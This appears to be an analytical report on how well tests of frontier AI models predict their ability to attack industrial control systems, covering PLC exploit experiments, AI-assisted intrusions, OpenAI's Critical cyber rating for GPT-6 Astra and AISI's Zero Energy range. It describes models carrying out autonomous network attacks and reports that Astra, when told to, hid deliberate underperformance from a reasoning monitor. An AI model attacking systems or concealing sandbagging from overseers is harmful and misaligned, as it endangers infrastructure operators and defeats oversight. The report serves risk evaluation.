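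For its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen ran 18 leading American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers on an office network and scored them using the network's own logs. Running the same 18 models in the OT laboratory could be a better test, because it would show whether their ranking holds when the target changes.

The office-network results showed a wide spread between models, as Frenos's did. All 18 models were among what Booz Allen called "the world's most advanced". Seventeen got into the network, but only Claude Mythos completed every stage of the attack. Wide differences between leading models therefore also occur outside industrial systems, even in the most heavily tested kind of environment, at least when the test requires a long chain of actions.

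Part of that ranking came from the setup. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that an inexpensive scaffold closed the gap between the models on an office network. A similar scaffold might also help Frenos's low scorers catch up. If so, a model's rank with a basic scaffold may reflect how much help it needs more than what it can eventually do.

Booz Allen concludes that existing cyber benchmarks largely measure what a model knows and miss its true capacity to attack. This is partly an advertisement for the company's own index, and it is unfair to cyber ranges, which already require models to act. It is a fairer criticism of planning tests. A model could score well on Frenos's test by knowing a lot about water treatment, while Booz Allen's method would give it credit only for actions recorded in the logs.

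CTFs for industrial systems fall somewhere between a written plan and a real machine. Alias Robotics, another security company, describes entering its AI agent in a 2025 contest organized by Dragos, an industrial security company. The challenges included analysing industrial network traffic. The agent ran on the company's own model, alias1, so its performance is little help in judging whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's scores carry over.

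### Compiled programs and a real controller

Tests on compiled programs measure part of the skill that firmware research requires. Half of Booz Allen's index comes from such a test, in which the model has to find vulnerabilities in real programs without the source code. In the easy version, the model searches a small section of code for flaws that testers have planted, and in the difficult version it searches a much larger section for previously unknown flaws.

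Claude Mythos scored 74 on this part and 86 on the office-network part, which put it first in the original ranking. Strong results on both are what one would expect if hacking skill carries over between kinds of work. They also fit Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had found flaws in closed-source software. The lower score on this part doesn't show that the model was worse at compiled code, because this score rises with the number and difficulty of the flaws a model finds, while the office-network score rises with how far it gets through an intrusion.

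The combined index is less useful for questions about firmware, because it is the plain average of the two parts:

index = (vulnerability score + intrusion score) / 2

Mythos therefore averages 80. A model that scored 70 on compiled code and 10 on the office network would average 40, and so would one with those scores reversed, but the first would interest someone studying a router far more. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the web page where the company updates its rankings, presents the average as a common measure of "overall cyber capability". For inferences about firmware, the vulnerability score alone is more useful than the average.

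Even that score doesn't account for the hardware. A tester can run a program compiled for an ordinary computer on any similar machine, pause it, and inspect its memory. Forescout's experiment shows how much harder the work can be on a real device without those conveniences.

#### What Forescout's model needed help with

Forescout's researchers had written a working exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the exploit, the second PLC's firmware and access to the physical device, but they had no source code and no way to look inside the device as it ran.

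The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model. When they asked it to locate a known flaw in the firmware, it pointed to a different one, which they think may be a previously unknown vulnerability. They set that aside for later investigation. In further sessions, the model confirmed the known flaw and could crash the device, but it could not take control of it.

The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a much larger context window, and told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware. They steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and helped it interpret parts of the compiled code. With this help, it ran chosen instructions on the second PLC. After solving the problem specific to that device, it produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

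The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage, excluding the earlier sessions with Sonnet 4.6. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* gives the same numbers for the whole exploit and describes the cost as "just $535.74", whereas Forescout had listed the cost among the limitations. Both views are defensible, since the sum is about six times what AISI paid for a long attempt on its corporate range with the same model, but would fit within the $1,000 budget of the least skilled attacker in the template by Goemans and colleagues.

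That attacker, the data analyst with no security background, could therefore have paid for the model but could not have told it which leads were false. The experiment suggests that a novice would have failed with these models, although nobody tested one.

The expert didn't clearly gain anything either. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit without AI in less time and for less money. This is Forescout's judgment, not a measured comparison, but it means the success is no evidence of uplift for a specialist. Someone who knows how to write exploits but has never worked on a PLC might benefit more, but the experiment didn't include anyone like that.

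#### What the broken device changes

After the adapted exploit worked, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to extend it into software for controlling the PLC remotely. One of the model's attempts permanently disabled the device during testing, but this doesn't change the main result, which is that the adaptation succeeded.

The loss shows why repeated attempts help less on hardware than on a copy of a program. If each attempt on a physical device has a 5% chance of ruining it, the device survives 20 attempts about 36% of the time and 50 attempts about 8% of the time. A larger token budget can't help after the only test device has stopped working. An attacker could buy spares or build an imitation, but that would take more money and skill.

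Forescout's researchers wanted lasting control, so they counted the ruined controller as a failure, but a saboteur who wanted a pump to stop might consider it a success. Sabin similarly notes that industrial networks can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even an unsuccessful attack may interrupt an essential service. A test that gives credit only for precise control will therefore underestimate how much harm a model that lacks such control could do.

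#### Whether exploit scores would have predicted it

Mainstream results for Opus 4.6 would have suggested, correctly, that it would have trouble taking control of an unfamiliar device alone. On Anthropic's Firefox test, it had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. However, no score on an automated test could have shown how much an expert's hints would help.

For the same reason, the result will be informative only for a limited time. Forescout writes that the barrier to this kind of work "is high today", but the models it used were well behind the best available. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had done far better on the Firefox test, and later models improved on that. A repeat with a current model would need less human help if exploitation skill carries over to PLCs even partly, but the result would be much the same if skill doesn't carry over because the bottleneck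 is knowledge of one manufacturer's hardware. Repeating the experiment with several models whose exploit scores are known would directly test whether the skill transfers.

Forescout expects the required expertise to fall, and it advises operators not to dismiss a vulnerability in an industrial device just because it seems hard to exploit. It also notes that attackers still have easier ways to cause many kinds of harm in industrial systems. Even convincing evidence that a model can't write exploits for PLCs therefore wouldn't show that it can't help someone damage a plant.

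### Evidence from real attacks

By the time these companies published their tests, attackers were already using AI against industrial equipment. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that US agencies issued an advisory on August 19 about a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States, which they called "an active threat." The agencies said unidentified attackers were looking for exposed controllers and developing ways to attack them, using AI-written scripts and known vulnerabilities.

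The advisory is evidence that attackers used AI, but it doesn't measure any model's capability. Investigators would need to know how many times attackers asked a model for help and how often the result worked to calculate a success rate, and they see only the activity that someone detects. The attackers may also have been able to write the same scripts themselves, in which case AI saved them time without giving them a new ability. That can still be dangerous, because faster attackers can go after more targets, but it is different from a model making the attack possible.

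Investigators know more about an intrusion at a water utility that began in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an attacker already inside the utility's office network used Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that passes data between the industrial systems and the business side. According to Dragos, AI models did much of the technical work. The techniques were mostly well documented, but the speed with which the models applied them stood out.

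Most of the work that Dragos describes took place on the IT network, where anyone who had seen the mainstream scores would have expected a model to be useful. Those scores would not have shown that an attacker can reach the industrial side with ordinary IT skill and no special knowledge of controllers. A developer who excluded industrial targets from a risk assessment because its model had never seen a PLC would have missed this route.

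Cases like these could also rebut a claim that a model can't help attack PLCs, if investigators showed that the model had given an attacker meaningful help. The Siemens campaign had a relevant target, but scripts "written by AI" could have come from almost any model. In the water utility case the model is known, but the work described is mainly the exploration of an office network. Neither case shows how much a given model can help with the controllers themselves, and a controlled test remains far more informative on that question.

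## OpenAI's Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model before outsiders have shown what it can do, and usually before anyone has tried it on industrial equipment. OpenAI had to do this in August 2026 for Astra, which it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tests covered browsers, operating systems and other mainstream software in depth, but included little firmware and no named test of operational technology (OT). Within four weeks, OpenAI went from saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability on its scale, to saying that it had.

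### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August statement about Astra, gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one.

The first concerns zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The model must be able to find such flaws at every level of severity, and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It must do this without a person's help. A hardened system is one to which its owner or maker has added extra protections. The second concerns whole attacks. The model must be able to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only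 a high-level goal.

The first condition requires "many" systems but doesn't list them, so a model could be rated Critical without being able to do anything to a PLC. The rating alone doesn't show which systems are at risk. OpenAI also doesn't define "critical systems" in the statement. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, describes the threshold in plain language as applying to "many well-protected systems" and drops the word "critical". A browser is well protected, but readers may disagree about whether it is critical in the way a power grid is.

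Both conditions also require hardened targets, and much industrial equipment isn't hardened. A model that could damage dozens of old, unprotected water plants but couldn't break into a modern browser might cause a great deal of harm without meeting either condition. A rating below Critical would therefore be weak evidence that such plants are safe.

### From suspicion to rating in 25 days

In its first statement, published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the day before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations. The evaluations, from the preceding few days, had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

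The statement contained no scores, so outsiders couldn't check the reason for the suspicion. In response to the suspicion, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic work, including during training, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

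Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes the announcement as the first time any model had posed such a risk. OpenAI had said only that Astra was the first model it was "designating at this level". OpenAI never assessed Anthropic's models under its framework, so the absence of an earlier Critical rating is not evidence of how risky they were.

### The systems behind the rating

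OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the details. The table groups the main results by the kind of system involved.

| Kind of system | Task | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | Exploit known flaws | Full marks on ExploitBench |
| Hardened browser | Find and exploit unknown flaws | Ran code outside the sandbox |
| Hardened operating system | Find and exploit unknown flaws | Went from ordinary user to full control |
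| Sandbox-type software and file parsers | Find and exploit flaws | 10 of 22 targets |
| Real products, including phones and databases | Reach a stated security goal | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Simulated networks | Carry out long operations | 9 of 10 scenarios at least once |
| Compiled programs, some of them firmware | Work out how the program behaves | 99.2% within four attempts |
| Industrial systems (OT) | No named test | None |

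The browser and operating-system experiments bear most directly on the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Forescout's model had needed that kind of help on a PLC. Astra had a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours for the operating system.

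Astra's perfect ExploitBench score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some historical flaws from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor. Remembering flaws would presumably help less with an obscure controller, because fewer flaws have been published for it.

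#### An outside tester's less clear result

Irregular tested Astra on real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports zero-day exploits in a widely used database and other products, but says that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets.

Both findings can be right. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened", and OpenAI's own experts may have given the model more time and more helper agents. But the disagreement means the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's internal experiments, which covered one browser and one operating system in depth. Extending those results to "many" critical systems requires an inference from tested systems to untested ones. That inference is fairly safe given the other results in the table, but OpenAI didn't say how many systems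 it considers enough.

Irregular's results are also a reason for caution about using difficulty to predict failure. Irregular sorts its challenges into tiers by how hard it expects them to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of these differences may be chance. Even so, it would have been wrong to infer from Sol's failure on 86% of the Easy challenges that it would solve almost none of the Hard ones. Goemans and colleagues recommended this kind of inference when they suggested testing the easiest risk models first. Results on the Elite tier did match the prediction, but the tier has only seven challenges, and by the usual calculation seven failures are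 consistent with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges.

#### Firmware and industrial systems

Firmware appears in one automated reverse-engineering test, SRE-Bench. The model gets compiled programs without source code and has to meet six objectives for each. The 262 programs include firmware, network protocols, file formats and malware. OpenAI gives no separate firmware score, but Astra scored 99.2% with four attempts at each program. That means it failed only two programs, so it must have solved nearly all the firmware unless the test included very little.

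This is the best evidence in the card that a lack of source code is no longer much of an obstacle for such a model. The evidence is narrower than it looks, because the test's designers derived all 262 programs from 19 originals, using different compilers and protections. The firmware may come from only one or two of those originals. The test also measures only whether a model understands the program. To attack a router, a model also has to find a flaw in the firmware and exploit it on the device.

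OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios that its safeguards must address. It says it assesses whether Astra reduces the skill, time or cost that an attack requires in each scenario. But it reports no separate finding for the infrastructure scenario, and none of the capability tests it describes is on industrial equipment. Its published evidence about the danger to infrastructure comes from browsers, phones and office-type networks.

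### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

If nobody has ever connected Astra to a particular PLC, the claim "Astra can attack it" is unsupported. "There is no evidence that Astra can attack it" is true, at least if "evidence" means direct evidence, and so is "We cannot rule out that Astra can attack it." A speaker could choose either of these true statements to describe the same absence of tests.

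The two standards suggest different defaults. If a company restricts a model only after showing that it *can* do something dangerous, whoever suspects danger has to prove it. An untested domain then counts in favor of release, because it produces no alarming results. A company that acts on "cannot rule out" must either show that the model lacks the dangerous capability or treat the model as though it has it, so gaps in testing count against release.

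Ruling out a Critical rating is hard for a strong model. Showing that Astra fell short of Critical would have required an inability argument, which rests on assumptions about which tests were chosen and how much effort went into them. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on potential capability, so they can show that a model has reached a threshold but not that it is below one.

A failed test is also weaker evidence of inability for Astra than for its predecessor. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no such concealment when they only told Astra that a monitor was watching, so the result shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, but not that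 it tends to. OpenAI still accepted that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

### When a suspicion is worth acting on

The case for acting before the evidence is complete is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *M* the harm that would follow if it did and nobody added safeguards, and *F* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when:

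*p* × *M* > *F*, or *p* > *F*/*M*

If the harm would be 20 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 5% chance of that harm is enough to justify them. If it would be 100 times as great, 1% is enough. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the chance must be twice as high to justify them. Nobody has good numbers for an attack on a water supply, so the formula mainly shows what people would have to disagree about. Someone can think it quite unlikely that a model could attack a PLC and still favor restrictions.

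Needless safeguards reduce the developer's revenue and also hinder defenders. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. If attackers have other models and defenders lose access to the best one, safeguards could even increase the harm. This is a good argument for giving vetted defenders access, as OpenAI planned to do, but it is less persuasive against the August measures, which were temporary and mostly applied inside the company.

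The obvious objection is that "cannot rule out" is true of almost anything untested, so a company that took the phrase literally would have to restrict every model in every domain. People may also hear it as "probably can".

The phrase "cannot rule out" is informative when specific evidence prompts it and specific action follows. OpenAI used it about Astra after a particular set of results, and had not placed Sol at that level. It then paused work, tightened security and ran more tests, and within 25 days it replaced the phrase with a definite Critical rating. Provisional statements should be resolved this way. The trigger was the weak part, because without scores outsiders could not tell in August how close Astra appeared to be to the threshold.

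The same defense doesn't apply to a bare statement that a model's OT ability "cannot be ruled out". OpenAI's trigger was strong performance in coding and cybersecurity generally. That reason applies to PLCs only if those skills transfer, and nobody has measured how far they do. The restrictions can still help in untested domains, because a model that refuses harmful hacking requests may also refuse such requests about PLCs, but how reliably it does so needs a separate test.

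#### Other ways to set the trigger

OpenAI had previously taken a broader precaution. In December 2025, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. The earlier policy needed no evidence about any particular model, so in a sense it accepted the objection and applied the warning to every new model. That can be sensible when the precaution is light. Preparing tests and safeguards is far less burdensome than stopping a training run, so a much smaller probability justifies it.

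Google DeepMind has tried to decide in advance which test results should prompt it to act. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework provided for early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", low enough to flag a model before it reached a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one such threshold for cyber that year without reaching the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Setting a threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company to justify not acting. But like any other test-based rule, it can miss untested skills, so an alert threshold on office-network tasks gives no warning about a skill those tasks don't require.

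OpenAI built precaution into its scoring of Astra's biology tests. Astra scored 63% on one set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, below OpenAI's rough threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This put three of the four tests for the High level above their thresholds, instead of two. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High in biology, and added that laboratory studies might change this.

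A model can therefore be "treated as High" when it may not have the capability, whereas "meets Critical" is a claim that it does. Counting refusals as successes would also be a useful check on tests such as Frenos's, where refusals may have lowered some models' scores.

### Zero Energy

In December, AISI published a different kind of evidence that supports OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range with stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted route, so the models had to find their own way through. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer version that OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical.

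Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it does not involve power plants. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

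| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

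Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on the success rate, so the result is much firmer than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs on Cooling Tower. The least skilled attacker in the template by Goemans and colleagues has a budget of $1,000, which would cover five runs at the median price. That attacker would still have to get past the safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

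GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less conclusive. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If Sol had twelve attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. Still, the contrast is too large to be luck. Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a claim that OpenAI's best public model couldn't solve this range would have been reasonable in August but badly out of date a few weeks later.

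AISI was most struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal, which is OpenAI's second condition for a Critical rating. OpenAI's September evidence had mostly concerned the first condition.

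#### How much the conditions helped the models

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. One was that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Irregular measured evasion directly, and average success was 51% for Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, even though success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. The gap between the models might therefore have been smaller on a network with staff defending it than it was in Zero Energy.

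AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models can move through a hardened network, but poor evidence of how well they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately in the next version.

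Other conditions are harder to weigh. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. They also had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which fairly describes the models' abilities under the conditions it tested but doesn't mean that they would do at least as well against a company with a security team.

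### From a company network to a plant

AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the range an "enterprise network" and includes no results on controllers or physical processes. Success on this IT range still affects the risk to an industrial plant, because many attacks on industrial systems start on the office network.

As on Cooling Tower, the chance of completing such an attack is *a*, the chance of getting through the IT part, times *b*, the chance of then completing the OT part. If, to use invented numbers, a model's *b* is 30% and its *a* rises from 10% to 90%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3% to 27%, even though its skill with industrial systems hasn't improved. A developer who relied on the IT network as an obstacle would therefore have to reassess the risk after Zero Energy, even without a new OT result.

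Zero Energy provides much less evidence about *b*. If *b* is zero, the product stays at zero however well the model handles office computers. Forming hypotheses and building tools ought to help with an undocumented protocol, since an engineer would approach one in much the same way. But the models practised this on ordinary computers, where feedback is better and mistakes do less damage than on industrial equipment. Booz Allen's laboratory tests strengthen the case for expecting OT skill, because they show that some frontier agents can move real equipment. Neither Zero Energy nor the laboratory tests show how reliably either version of Astra could move such equipment.

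NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responds to AISI's results by warning in its standfirst that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." That warning covers far more than the kind of network AISI tested. It is still sensible advice for a waterworks operator, who also has an office network and doesn't need to know whether Astra's abilities extend to pumps before securing that network.

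### Why the builders' surprise matters

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI meant it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The people who made that forecast were unusually well placed to get it right. They had built the network, tested many earlier models on similar ones, and had expert help closing off the easy routes. They were also predicting performance in corporate IT, the kind of network they had studied most. They were still very wrong, so a developer who predicts that a model will fail on a PLC, without any PLC results, deserves even less confidence.

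The misconfiguration explains some of the surprise, though nobody can say how much. AISI made its forecast for the range it thought it had built, but the models started with more access than that range would have given them. A range that stayed unsolved for as long as its builders expected would not have made headlines, so a reader who counts surprises in the news will overestimate how often evaluators are wrong.

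This wasn't an isolated error, however. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upward this year. Random errors would have gone in both directions, but these have mostly been underestimates. Underestimates are the errors that matter for inability claims, because a prediction that a model can't do something fails only when the model is more capable than expected. Goemans and colleagues suggested using expert judgment to support the step from hacking puzzles to infrastructure, but AISI's record means that such judgment has recently tended to underestimate models even where experts had plenty of data. The record doesn't show that models are about to master industrial protocols, where progress may be slower and feedback scarcer.
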